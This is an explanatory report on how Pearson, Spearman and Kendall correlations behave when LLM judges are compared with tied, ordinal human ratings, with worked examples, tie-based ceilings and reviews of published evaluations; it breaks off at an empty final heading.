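# Why Pearson and Spearman correlation with human scores can mislead when testing LLM judges on ordinal ratings

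## How LLM judges are compared with human ratings

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores the quality of a text. Developers use LLM judges on summaries, translations, medical advice and chatbot answers, where there is no single correct text and too much output for people to read it all. Before relying on a judge, they usually run it on a sample of texts that people have already rated and report the correlation between the two sets of scores, most often as Pearson's r or Spearman's ρ. They treat a high coefficient as evidence that the judge can replace human raters. But human ratings take few values and often cluster at one of them. Under those conditions, the coefficient depends on the rating scale, the share of texts at each rating and how the researcher pools the texts, as well as on the judge.

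### The judge and the human ratings

In the simplest arrangement, the judge reads one text at a time and returns one number. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) call this pointwise evaluation in their survey, *LLMs-as-Judges*. The judge can instead pick the better of two texts or rank a whole list. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) give a typical pointwise prompt in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*. It names the task, defines one criterion such as fluency, and supplies the source text and the text to score. The model must write a short analysis and then, on the next line, the word "Rating" and a number on a stated scale. The number of different values a score can take is called the score granularity. It is five when a model answers once on a scale of 1 to 5, and it was 41 when Gao and colleagues averaged ten sampled answers on the same scale.

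LLM judges are cheap and fast, but they make errors. The survey by Li and colleagues lists biases toward longer answers, whatever their content, and toward text that the same model wrote. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), describes judges that rewarded fluent writing despite factual mistakes. Researchers therefore check judges against human ratings, which they treat as the standard because judges replace human opinion. This check is called meta-evaluation. It also applies to older automatic metrics, and this report uses "scorer" to cover both those metrics and LLM judges.

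SummEval, a widely used dataset for comparing LLM judges with human ratings, contains 1,600 summaries, one by each of 16 systems for each of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The average of the three expert ratings can take 13 values, from 1 to 5 in steps of a third. Chatbot datasets have the same structure, with several answers to each prompt and one or more raters scoring each answer on a short scale.

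### Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ_b

Let x stand for the judge's score of an answer, z for the human rating, and x̄ and z̄ for their averages. Pearson's r is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(z − z̄) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(z − z̄)² )

The numerator of Pearson's correlation grows when answers that people rated above average also get above-average scores from the judge. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line when the judge's scores are plotted against the human ratings.

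Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks. The researcher replaces each score with its position in the sorted list, then applies the formula above. Tied answers share a midrank, the average of the positions they would occupy. For example, two answers tied for third and fourth place both get 3.5.

Kendall's τ_b works on pairs of answers. A pair is concordant if human and judge put its two answers in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs, Tx pairs that only the judge ties and Tz pairs that only the human ties,

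τ_b = (C − D) / √( (C + D + Tx) × (C + D + Tz) )

Pairs that both sides tie drop out. Here are five answers, which a person rated from 1 to 5 and a judge scored from 1 to 10:

| Answer | Human rating | Judge score | Human midrank | Judge rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 3.5 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 3.5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

For Pearson's r, the sum of products is 10 and the two sums of squares are 26 and 5.2, so r = 10/√135.2 = 0.860. For Spearman's ρ, the corresponding figures on the ranks are 8.5, 10 and 9.5, so ρ = 8.5/√95 = 0.872. Of the ten pairs, eight are concordant, one (A and B) is discordant, and one (C and D) is tied in the human ratings, so Kendall's τ_b = 7/√(9 × 10) = 0.738. τ_b counts pairs and usually comes out lower than ρ on the same data, so the lower value is not a harsher assessment of the judge.

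Many papers print a different formula for ρ, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an answer's two ranks and n is the number of answers. This shortcut equals ρ only when neither side has ties. The error is harmless on the five answers above, where the shortcut gives 0.875 instead of 0.872, but more ties can make it serious. Suppose the person had given all five answers a 4. The ratings would then contain no information about order, and ρ would be undefined because its denominator is zero. The shortcut would still return 0.5, as it does for any number of answers when the person's ratings are all the same and the judge's scores are all different. Both Gao and colleagues and the survey by Li and colleagues print the shortcut without a warning about ties. Common statistical software uses midranks, so the problem mainly affects code written from the printed formula.

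The survey makes a similar mistake with Kendall's τ. It recommends τ for data with many ties, but the formula it gives, (C − D) divided by the total number of pairs, doesn't adjust for ties. This formula gives 0.70 in the example and cannot reach 1 if any pair is tied.

None of the three coefficients measures whether the judge gave the same rating as the human. Pearson's r stays the same if someone adds a constant to every judge score or multiplies them all by a positive number. A judge that always scores one point below the human therefore gets r = 1 without ever agreeing. *Optimizing the role of human evaluation in LLM-based spoken document summarization systems* (Kroll and Kraus, 2024) objects to the usual practice because correlation measures association, and two sets of scores with no value in common can correlate perfectly. Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ_b also stay the same under any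 change to the scores that preserves their order and ties. Replacing the judge's 9 for answer E with 100 leaves ρ at 0.872 and τ_b at 0.738, while r falls to 0.71.

### Ordinal scales, ties and the rating mix

A rating from 1 to 5 is ordinal. A 4 is better than a 3, but the difference in quality between a 3 and a 4 may not equal the difference between a 4 and a 5. Raters may also use the scale differently. Kroll and Kraus expect each rater to have a personal baseline for what a 4 is, particularly when nobody has calibrated the scale with examples.

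Short scales force ties, and the number of ties depends on how the ratings are spread across the scale. Gao and colleagues list a tie ratio for each of their datasets. In SummEval, people rated the coherence and consistency of the same summaries on the same scale. The tie ratio is 0.10 for coherence, where the average rating is about 3.4, and 0.67 for consistency, where the average is about 4.7 and most summaries are near the top of the scale. In WebNLG 2020, a dataset of texts that programs wrote from structured data, people used a scale of 0 to 100, and the tie ratio never exceeds 0.05.

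The mix of answers also depends on how researchers choose them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares judges with people on 300 samples of model behavior, drawn from the low, middle and high thirds of the judges' scores. According to the paper, this deliberately wide range improves the agreement statistics, which apply only to those samples.

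### Four ways of grouping the scores

When a dataset covers several systems and many prompts, researchers can compute different correlations depending on which answers they compare with each other. Gao and colleagues define four ways to group the answers, and researchers can use any of the three coefficients with each.

| Grouping | Other names | Calculation | In SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | global, dataset-level | one coefficient over all answers | 1 coefficient over 1,600 summaries |
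| Within prompt | input-level | one coefficient per prompt, then the average | 100 coefficients over 16 summaries each |
| Per system | item-level | one coefficient per system, then the average | 16 coefficients over 100 summaries each |
| System averages | system-level | average each system's scores, then one coefficient | 1 coefficient over 16 averages |

These groupings suit different uses. A developer who wants to know which of 16 systems is best overall needs the system averages. A developer who wants the judge to pick the best answer to a prompt needs the within-prompt grouping, because a pooled coefficient also reflects differences between prompts and can mislead. With ordinal ratings, the human may give every answer to a prompt the same rating. That prompt then has no within-prompt coefficient, and the researcher must leave it out or assign it a value.

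Papers name these groupings inconsistently. In the psychometric paper, "item-level" means a pooled correlation over the 300 samples, whereas Gao and colleagues use the term for the per-system grouping. In the 2022 WMT shared task, a yearly comparison of translation scorers, "segment-level" referred to three different groupings. Some papers do not state their grouping.

Averaging ratings before computing a correlation can change the result a great deal. Over the 300 samples, the psychometric paper reports Pearson correlations from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the ratings for each of the 25 models raised agreement substantially, as expected, because averages cancel much of the chance error in single ratings. A high correlation on model averages is therefore weak evidence that a judge scores individual answers well.

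A correlation can also rest on very few numbers. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports ρ = 0.60 between human and judge averages per model, with a p-value of 0.28. This means that if the two sets of scores were unrelated, a coefficient at least that far from zero would still occur about 28% of the time. By the usual approximation, a ρ of 0.60 has this p-value when there are five models. The paper calls the alignment moderate, but five averages could easily produce such a coefficient by chance.

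### How common the practice is

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 1% used an LLM judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Of the 679 papers with an LLM judge, only 254 explicitly compared it with human judgments. The paper's checklist advises researchers to report the judge's correlation on a public benchmark if one covers the criterion, and otherwise to collect human ratings and report "appropriate correlation or agreement metrics". It does not specify which coefficient or grouping is appropriate.

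Li and colleagues searched for healthcare studies from January 2023 to February 2026. Their synthesis includes 13 studies that report a correlation between judge and experts, ten with Pearson's r and three with Spearman's ρ. The coefficients range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. DeepSeek-R1 reached an r of 0.938 on one dimension of a psychosocial safety rubric, while GPT-4o reached only 0.483 on counseling responses. Li and colleagues attribute the low coefficients mostly to open-ended counseling and clinical text with many criteria. That may be right, but the studies also differ in their scales and in the answers they sampled, so these coefficients cannot be used to rank the judges. The review also advises readers to interpret correlation separately from agreement, which it summarizes from other sets of studies. The median agreement rate was 0.83 over 13 studies, and the median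 Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.78 over ten studies.

Essay grading has a stronger tradition of using agreement statistics. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) covers 65 studies. It records quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large rating errors more than small ones, for 38 of them, and Pearson's r or Spearman's ρ for 22. The correlations range from 0.05 to 0.91.

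Some papers report both correlation and agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests judges first with Pearson's r, counting 0.80 and above as "very strong", and then with Cohen's kappa. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares a judge with the mean of 16 experts on a 1 to 5 scale, using rank correlations and the share of scores within one point of that mean. The judge correlated better with the mean than the experts did with one another, which the paper counts in the judge's favor. But the comparison is uneven, because a mean of 16 ratings contains much less chance error than a single expert's ratings. Almost any competent rater would therefore correlate better with the mean than with a colleague.

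### The usual argument for Spearman

Researchers who choose a rank correlation for ordinal ratings give similar reasons. Braun and Forell (2026), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, write that measuring agreement with experts calls for statistics suited to ordinal data, and that Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ assume neither a linear relationship nor a normal distribution. Li and colleagues add in their survey that ρ is less sensitive to outliers and fits tasks where order matters more than exact values. Kroll and Kraus point out that Pearson's r is sensitive to outliers and assumes normality, yet the papers they reviewed report it without plots or descriptive statistics to show that it suits the data.

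The strongest objection to using Pearson's r on ordinal ratings is that it treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which a rank correlation does not need to do. Normality matters for the standard significance tests and confidence intervals, but r can be computed on data of any shape. Outliers are a concern for scorers with an unlimited range, but a judge on a 1 to 5 scale cannot give a score like 100.

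The spacing between midranks, however, depends on how many answers have each rating. If 5 of 100 answers have a human rating of 2, 15 have a 3, 60 have a 4 and 20 have a 5, their midranks are 3, 13, 50.5 and 90.5. In the calculation of ρ, the step from 3 to 4 is then almost four times as large as the step from 2 to 3, only because so many answers have a 4. With 25 answers at each rating, the midranks would be 13, 38, 63 and 88, and all the steps would be equal. Spearman's ρ therefore avoids assuming that the steps between ratings are equal, but the steps it uses can differ from one set of answers to the next.

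## A judge that orders every answer correctly on a finer scale

Ties also matter when a judge uses a finer scale than the human raters. Such a judge can put every answer in the right order and still get a lower Spearman's ρ than a judge that makes a mistake.

### Ten answers and two judges

Suppose a person rates ten answers from 1 to 5 and gives eight 5s, one 4 and one 3. Judge A scores the same answers from 0 to 100. It gives its lowest score to the answer the person rated 3, its next lowest to the one rated 4, and eight different, higher scores to those rated 5, so it never reverses the person's order. Judge B scores from 1 to 5 and gives the same ratings as the person, except that it swaps the 4 and the 3.

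| Human rating | Human midrank | Judge A's score | A's rank | Judge B's score | B's midrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (eight answers) | 6.5 | 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 | 3 to 10 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 45 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Judge A gets ρ = 0.70 and judge B gets 0.98. The human midranks average 5.5. Their differences from that average are 1 for each 5, −3.5 for the 4 and −4.5 for the 3. The squares of these differences add up to 40.5. Judge A's ranks run from 1 to 10 without ties, so their squared differences add up to 82.5. The products of the human and judge A differences add up to 40.5, which gives ρ = 40.5/√(40.5 × 82.5) = 0.70. For judge B, the products add up to 39.5. B has the same ties as the human scores, so its sum of squares is also 40.5 and its ρ is 39.5/40.5 = 0.98.

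Pearson's r is higher for A than for B. For A, the sum of products is 120.5 and the sums of squares are 4.1 and 4,602.5, so r = 120.5/√(4.1 × 4,602.5) = 0.88. For B, r = 3.1/4.1 = 0.76. B's swap lowers r much more than it lowers ρ. The 3 and the 4 are a full step apart on the rating scale, but their midranks differ by only 1, while those of the 4 and the 5s differ by 4.5, so swapping the two worst answers lowers ρ only slightly. Like ρ, Kendall's τ_b is higher for B, at 0.88 against 0.61 for A.

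For most purposes A is the better judge. Relabeling A's scores below 30 as 3, those from 30 to 50 as 4 and those above 50 as 5 reproduces the human ratings exactly. No relabeling that keeps B's order can undo its swap. A developer looking for the worst answer would also find it with A but not with B.

### The highest ρ for a judge without ties

The 0.70 is the highest ρ that any judge without ties could get on these ten ratings. Consider a judge that gives every answer a different score and never contradicts a human ordering. The answers with a given human rating then fill a block of consecutive places in the judge's ranking, and the average of those places is the human midrank. Each of the judge's ranks is therefore the human midrank plus a deviation, and the deviations average zero within each block. They add nothing to the sum of products, which equals the human sum of squares, so

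ρ = √( variance of the human midranks / variance of the judge's ranks )

The ranks of n answers without ties have a variance of (n² − 1)/12. Giving t answers the same midrank removes the variation among their t ranks. Adding up these losses over all the human ratings gives

ρ = √( 1 − Σ(t³ − t)/(n³ − n) )

where t is the number of answers with each rating. In the example only the eight 5s are tied, so ρ = √(1 − 504/990) = 0.70. In a large sample the formula depends only on p, the share of answers at each rating:

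ρ = √(1 − Σp³)

This is a ceiling because the sum of products is largest when the judge's order matches the human order. Kendall's τ_b has a similar ceiling. Every pair with different human ratings is concordant, and every other pair is tied only in the human ratings, so the highest τ_b is √(1 − Σp²).

Because the shares are cubed, the largest one almost entirely determines the ceiling on ρ. If 2, 3, 5, 10 and 80% of the answers are rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively, Σp³ is 0.513, of which the 80% share contributes 0.512. The highest ρ a judge without ties can reach is then 0.70. Many readers would call a ρ of 0.65 moderate, but on such data it is close to the maximum for that judge.

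The ceiling does not apply to a judge that gives tied scores. A judge with five possible scores can reach ρ = 1 if it ties exactly the answers that the person tied. Dividing ρ by the ceiling can therefore help compare two judges that never give ties across different datasets, but it would be unfair to a judge that uses the human scale.

### The same calculation for Pearson's r

Write the judge's score as h + d, where h is the human rating and d is the judge's extra detail, which averages zero among the answers with each rating. The detail is then uncorrelated with the rating. The covariance of the judge's scores with the ratings is Var h, the variance of the ratings, while the variance of the judge's scores is Var h + Var d. Therefore

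r = √( Var h / (Var h + Var d) )

Pearson's r depends on the size of the detail relative to the spread of the ratings, not on the unit of the scores. Suppose the judge spreads the answers with each rating evenly over one scale step, so that answers with a 4 get scores from 3.5 to 4.5. The variance of d is then 1/12. With 80% of the answers at 5 and the other shares as before, the variance of the ratings is 0.753, and r = √(0.753/0.836) = 0.95.

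This table compares the ceilings with that value of r. Where there are only two ratings, they are one step apart.

| Shares of the ratings, lowest first | Highest ρ without judge ties | Highest τ_b without judge ties | r with detail spread over one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 5, 15, 60, 20% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 50, 50% | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 2, 3, 5, 10, 80% | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
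| 10, 90% | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.72 |

Spearman's ρ and Pearson's r are the same when each rating has an equal number of answers. They differ widely when 80% of the answers have the same rating, because ranking the judge's scores spreads those answers over 80% of the range of ranks, while the raw scores keep them within one step on the rating scale.

Pearson's r loses this advantage when the judge gives very different scores to answers that the person rated equal. Suppose judge A had scored the 3 and the 4 at 40 and 45, and the eight 5s at 50, 57, 64 and so on to 99. The order would still be right and ρ would still be 0.70, but r would fall from 0.88 to 0.64. A researcher who chooses r therefore needs to check how widely the judge spreads its scores within each human rating, which a scatter plot shows.

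### Where finer scores come from

LLM judges often score on much finer scales than the people they are compared with. The simplest way to get finer scores is to ask for a number from 0 to 100, but a wider scale does not guarantee fewer ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested judges on pairs of answers using 9-point and 99-point scales. When they used GPT-4o's most likely score, 17% of the pairs tied on the 9-point scale and 20% tied on the 99-point scale.

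A wider scale does not necessarily make a judge agree more with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six language models scored 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The study measured agreement between the average human and average model scores with an intraclass correlation coefficient, which falls when one side scores consistently higher. The coefficient was 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840 on the three scales. But the students and models could give fractional scores on every scale, so the study varied the range of the scale but not how finely they could score.

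Researchers can also sample several scores for the same answer and average them, or use the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible score. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. At the point where the judge would write its score, the researcher multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results:

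score = Σ p(s) × s

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of harmful behavior in fine-tuned models, uses GPT-4o to score the alignment and coherence of answers from 0 to 100. Each score is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. For example, if the judge assigns a probability of 60% to "30" and 40% to "40", the score is 34.

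*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) presents an influential version of the method, in a judge for summaries and dialogue. Liu and colleagues had noticed that one number, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, often dominated the judge's scores, and that models usually answered with whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, both of which produce many ties. They used token probabilities with GPT-3.5. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so they estimated them from 20 sampled answers. The average of 20 whole-number answers on a scale of 1 to 5 can take 81 values.

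The practice has also spread to research on word meaning. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) describes the probability-weighted mean and the most likely answer as the two typical ways to get word ratings from a model.

How much detail the weighted mean adds depends on the prompt. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that asking GPT-4o to explain its judgment before scoring concentrated the probability on fewer scores. The average standard deviation, as a share of the scale, fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on one benchmark. The weighted mean then stays close to the most likely score.

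### The penalty in published comparisons

*Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in T2IScoreScore, a benchmark for scorers that measure how well a generated image matches its prompt. For each of 165 prompts, the benchmark has a set of images with increasing numbers of errors, and it computes Spearman's ρ between the error counts and a scorer's output. Many images have the same number of errors, so the reference values contain ties.

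Saxon and colleagues give an example of four images with 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors. A scorer that gives them 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 gets a perfect ρ, ignoring the sign. A scorer that gives them 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0 also orders them correctly, but its ρ is only 0.95 by the formula above. They write that this systematically disadvantages CLIPScore and ALIGNScore, two scorers that take little compute and have continuous output, relative to scorers that use a vision-language model and produce few distinct values.

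The penalty may be large enough to affect the paper's comparison. ALIGNScore had an average ρ of 0.739, and the best vision-language scorer had 0.796. On a sequence with three images at each of three error counts, a perfect continuous scorer would get only 0.95. A proportional loss for ALIGNScore would be about 0.04, which is most of the gap between the two scorers. Allowing for this strengthens the paper's main finding, that scorers that need little compute do surprisingly well.

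In *G-EVAL*, Liu and colleagues make a more direct comparison by testing the same judge on the SummEval summaries with and without the finer scores. They computed the correlations within each news article. With GPT-4, the finer scores raised the average ρ from 0.502 to 0.514 but lowered the average Kendall's τ from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher τ of the whole-number version to its ties and warn against comparing that version with other scorers on τ.

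The results for the separate criteria fit the ceilings. On coherence, where human ties are rare, the finer scores raised ρ by 0.022 and lowered τ by 0.015. On consistency, where human ties are common, they raised ρ by only 0.006 and lowered τ by 0.034. With GPT-3.5, τ rose on coherence and fell on consistency. The finer scores evidently helped to order summaries that people had rated differently, which is also why they often raise correlations in practice. But they hurt τ more where people's ratings had more ties.

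Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, looked for a related effect by computing Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ for every comparison, both on the original values and on values rounded to the nearest whole number. The human ratings were averages for thousands of words on 13 features, such as how exciting a word is or how strongly people associate it with taste. The models' ratings were probability-weighted means.

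Rounding made little difference in most cases. Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ generally agreed well, except on taste and smell, where r was considerably higher. Few words have much to do with taste or smell, so most ratings are near the bottom of the scale. Conde and colleagues explain that r depends mainly on the few words with high ratings, while ρ gives weight to tiny differences among the many words with low ones.

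This study is weaker evidence for the ceiling than G-Eval is. The human ratings were averages with many possible values, so ties did not limit ρ in the original data, and rounding coarsened both the human and the model ratings. But the gap on taste and smell has a similar cause to judge A's low ρ. In both cases, ranking spreads a large group of nearly equal items over most of the scale.

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, when they compared models of the brain with measured brain activity. A model that predicts only categories might predict that any two animals produce equally similar activity, which creates many ties, while a more detailed model predicts a different value for every pair. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, warn that Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ_b are more likely than τ_a to rank the simplified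 model above the detailed one even when the detailed one is true. They recommend τ_a, which does not adjust for ties and gives no credit for tied predictions.

A later paper, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), proposes a faster alternative called ρ_a, which is the average value of Spearman's ρ when all ties are broken at random. A scorer gains nothing by tying answers, because random tie-breaking gives every scorer the same spread of ranks. For the ten answers, ρ_a is 40.5/82.5 = 0.491 for judge A and 39.5/82.5 = 0.479 for judge B, so A scores slightly higher. But ties in the human ratings still lower both judges' scores. No judge could get more than 0.491 on these ratings, so ρ_a is useful for comparing judges on the same answers but hard to interpret alone.

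### Whether the extra detail is noise

But judge A may deserve its penalty. If the eight answers that the person rated 5 were equally good, the 35 points between A's lowest and highest scores for them are error. Conde and colleagues similarly argue that the difference between word ratings of 1.01 and 1.02 has no psychological meaning. *Transformation of Mean Opinion Scores* (2020) makes a similar case for speech quality, where researchers compare average ratings of different recording conditions. It treats averages that are close enough together as possible ties, and finds that missing such ties affects ρ most when there are fewer than 15 conditions.

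Neither ρ nor r can show whether the detail is noise. Shuffling A's eight highest scores among the eight answers rated 5 would leave ρ at 0.70 and r at 0.88, because those answers all have the same human rating. The penalty is therefore the same whether A orders them perfectly or randomly. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as people's direct comparisons of answers they had rated equal.

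Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected such comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five annotators judged each pair of answers to a prompt. They rated both answers from 1 to 5, then said which was better and by how much, with no option to call them equally good. Annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that comparisons can reveal differences that are lost in a five-point rating.

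That conclusion is plausible, but chance could produce much of the 45.5%. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar choices and rounded the result, and a pair showed no preference only if the result was zero. Suppose two answers were truly equal and every annotator picked one at random as slightly better. At least three annotators would agree, giving the pair a preference, in 25% of cases with three annotators, 62.5% with four and 100% with five. We therefore cannot tell from the 45.5% how many of the equally rated answers really differed in quality.

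Repeated judgments better show how stable small differences are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot answers and could also call them about the same. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. When they had first called an answer much better, they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). When they had called it slightly better, they preferred it again in only 17 of 29 (58.6%). With 29 comparisons, the true rate for slight preferences could be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. The result suggests that people's small preferences are quite noisy, but the sample is too small to estimate how noisy.

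However, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments of visual appeal, found that annotators agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs than when they rated them one at a time. The correlation between each annotator's ranking and the consensus ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings. Annotators who declared more ties in the comparisons agreed less with the consensus, which the paper interprets as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality. But ties alone can lower a rank correlation with a consensus that has few ties, so the statistic may account for part of this pattern.

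The objection is about the extra detail in a judge's scores, which these studies of people's preferences don't address. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested that detail on RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 pairs of answers, each with a label for the better one. They selected the pairs in which both answers had the same most likely score from a judge, and checked whether the probability-weighted mean score could still identify the better answer. On a 9-point scale, it did so for 72% of GPT-4o's ties and 69% of those from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, compared with 50% for guessing. So the extra detail contains information about quality, but also a lot of error.

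However, each pair in RewardBench has a known better answer, and many of the pairs probably differ more in quality than two answers that one person would rate 5. A closer test would take the equally rated pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, keep those on which nearly all the annotators chose the same answer, and count how often a judge's finer scores favor that answer. If the rate were near 50%, the extra detail in the scores would be noise for separating equally rated answers, and rounding them to the human scale would lose nothing useful for that purpose.

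## The same judge tested on different mixes of ratings

A correlation can also change when the judge stays the same and only the sample of answers changes. Suppose people label answers as good or bad, and a judge gives the correct label to 90% of the good answers and 90% of the bad ones. A researcher tests it first on 1,000 answers, half of them good, and then on 1,000 answers, 95% of them good.

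| | 50% good | 95% good |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers labeled good | 450 | 855 |
| Good answers labeled bad | 50 | 95 |
| Bad answers labeled good | 50 | 5 |
| Bad answers labeled bad | 450 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.50, and with 99% good answers it would be 0.26. In the second sample the judge labels 140 answers bad, but only 45 of them are. A developer who deleted all 140 would remove about two good answers for each bad one, so the lower coefficient reflects a real problem with using the judge on such data. But a reader who compared 0.80 in one paper with 0.50 in another could wrongly conclude that the second paper had a worse judge.

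### Why r, ρ and τ_b are equal on two ratings

The table gives one correlation because Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ_b are the same when human and judge both use two labels. Call the four counts, from top to bottom, a, b, c and d. Pearson's r is then

r = (ad − bc) / √( (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) )

Spearman's ρ replaces the two labels with their midranks. With only two labels, this is an increasing linear rescaling, which leaves r unchanged, so ρ = r. For Kendall's τ_b, a concordant pair combines a good answer labeled good with a bad answer labeled bad, so there are ad concordant pairs and, similarly, bc discordant pairs. The human labels differ on (a + b)(c + d) pairs and the judge's labels differ on (a + c)(b + d), so τ_b is the same fraction as r.

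Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) review this classical result in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* and note that the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are also the same number. Reporting several of these coefficients on binary labels therefore adds no evidence beyond reporting one. The 24 papers they surveyed mostly reported several correlations together for graded scores, where the coefficients differ, and used accuracy, F1 or kappa for binary labels.

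The equality can fail when there is a third value. For example, some judges can answer "cannot assess", which a researcher may place halfway between the other two values. The distance between the midranks of two neighboring values is half the total number of answers with those two values. The three midranks are therefore equally spaced only if the lowest and highest values are equally common. If they aren't, ρ and r generally differ.

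### Restriction of range on a five-point scale

With more than two ratings, the mix affects Pearson's r through the variance of the human ratings. Suppose the judge's score is the human rating plus an error with a variance of 0.5, whatever the rating. This error takes the place of the extra detail d in the earlier formula for r, so

r = √( Var h / (Var h + 0.5) )

The next table applies this to four mixes of ratings. The values of ρ are for large samples with normally distributed errors.

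| Shares of ratings 1 to 5 | Variance of the ratings | r | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 0, 0, 0, 50% | 4.00 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20% | 2.00 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 10, 20, 40, 20, 10% | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 5, 10, 80% | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The judge is equally accurate in all four rows. It gives the higher score to the better of two answers 84% of the time when their ratings are one apart, and 98% of the time when they are two apart. Statisticians call the drop in correlation "restriction of range". When most answers have similar ratings, the same errors are larger relative to the differences between answers. Spearman's ρ falls much further than r in the last row, partly because a judge that gives no tied scores cannot reach a ρ above 0.70 on that mix.

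A researcher who knows the variance of the human ratings can correct for its effect on r. Solving the formula for the error variance gives Var h × (1 − r²)/r², which is 0.5 in every row. Judges in two studies may therefore be equally accurate even if their correlations are very different, and a reader can check this if both papers report the standard deviation of the human ratings. The conversion assumes that the judge's scores are on the human scale and that its errors are equally large at every rating, but either assumption can fail. For instance, a judge that cannot score above 5 can only err downward on answers rated 5.

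Restriction of range is also a common explanation for disappointing results. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, the rank correlation between the judge's and the experts' scores was not statistically significant for actionability, one of the rated dimensions. The paper attributes this to the judge and the experts both giving near-maximum scores, which left little variance. This is plausible, but a judge that gave nearly everything a high score because it could not recognize actionable advice would produce the same result. Only a sample with more poor answers could separate the two explanations.

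A wider range of ratings raises the correlation, but published comparisons rarely isolate this effect. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compares each model's average guardedness score from people with its average from LLM judges. The two averages correlated at 0.78 when people and judges scored the same deliberately varied set of 300 samples, and at 0.63 when the judges' averages covered all 2,500 samples. The wider range in the smaller set may explain some of the gap. However, the judges' averages in the second comparison also included 2,200 samples that no person had rated, which would lower the correlation by itself.

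### How ranking changes the distances between ratings

The mix of ratings determines which mistakes affect Spearman's ρ most, because it sets the spacing of the midranks. For 100 answers with the last mix in the table, the midranks of ratings 1 to 5 are 1.5, 4, 8, 15.5 and 60.5. Ratings 4 and 5 are 45 ranks apart, while ratings 1 and 4 are only 14 apart.

Two hypothetical judges each copy the human ratings except for one swap. The first swaps the scores of an answer rated 4 and one rated 5, and the second swaps the scores of an answer rated 1 and one rated 4.

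| Judge's mistake | ρ | r |
|---|---|---|
| swaps a 4 and a 5 | 0.950 | 0.987 |
| swaps a 1 and a 4 | 0.995 | 0.880 |

Confusing a good answer with a very good one lowers ρ about ten times as much as confusing a terrible answer with a good one, because the loss depends on the square of the distance between the midranks. The second mistake, however, lowers Pearson's r nine times as much as the first. Most developers would also consider the second mistake worse, especially if the judge's job is to catch terrible answers.

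### How a few extreme items dominate Pearson's r

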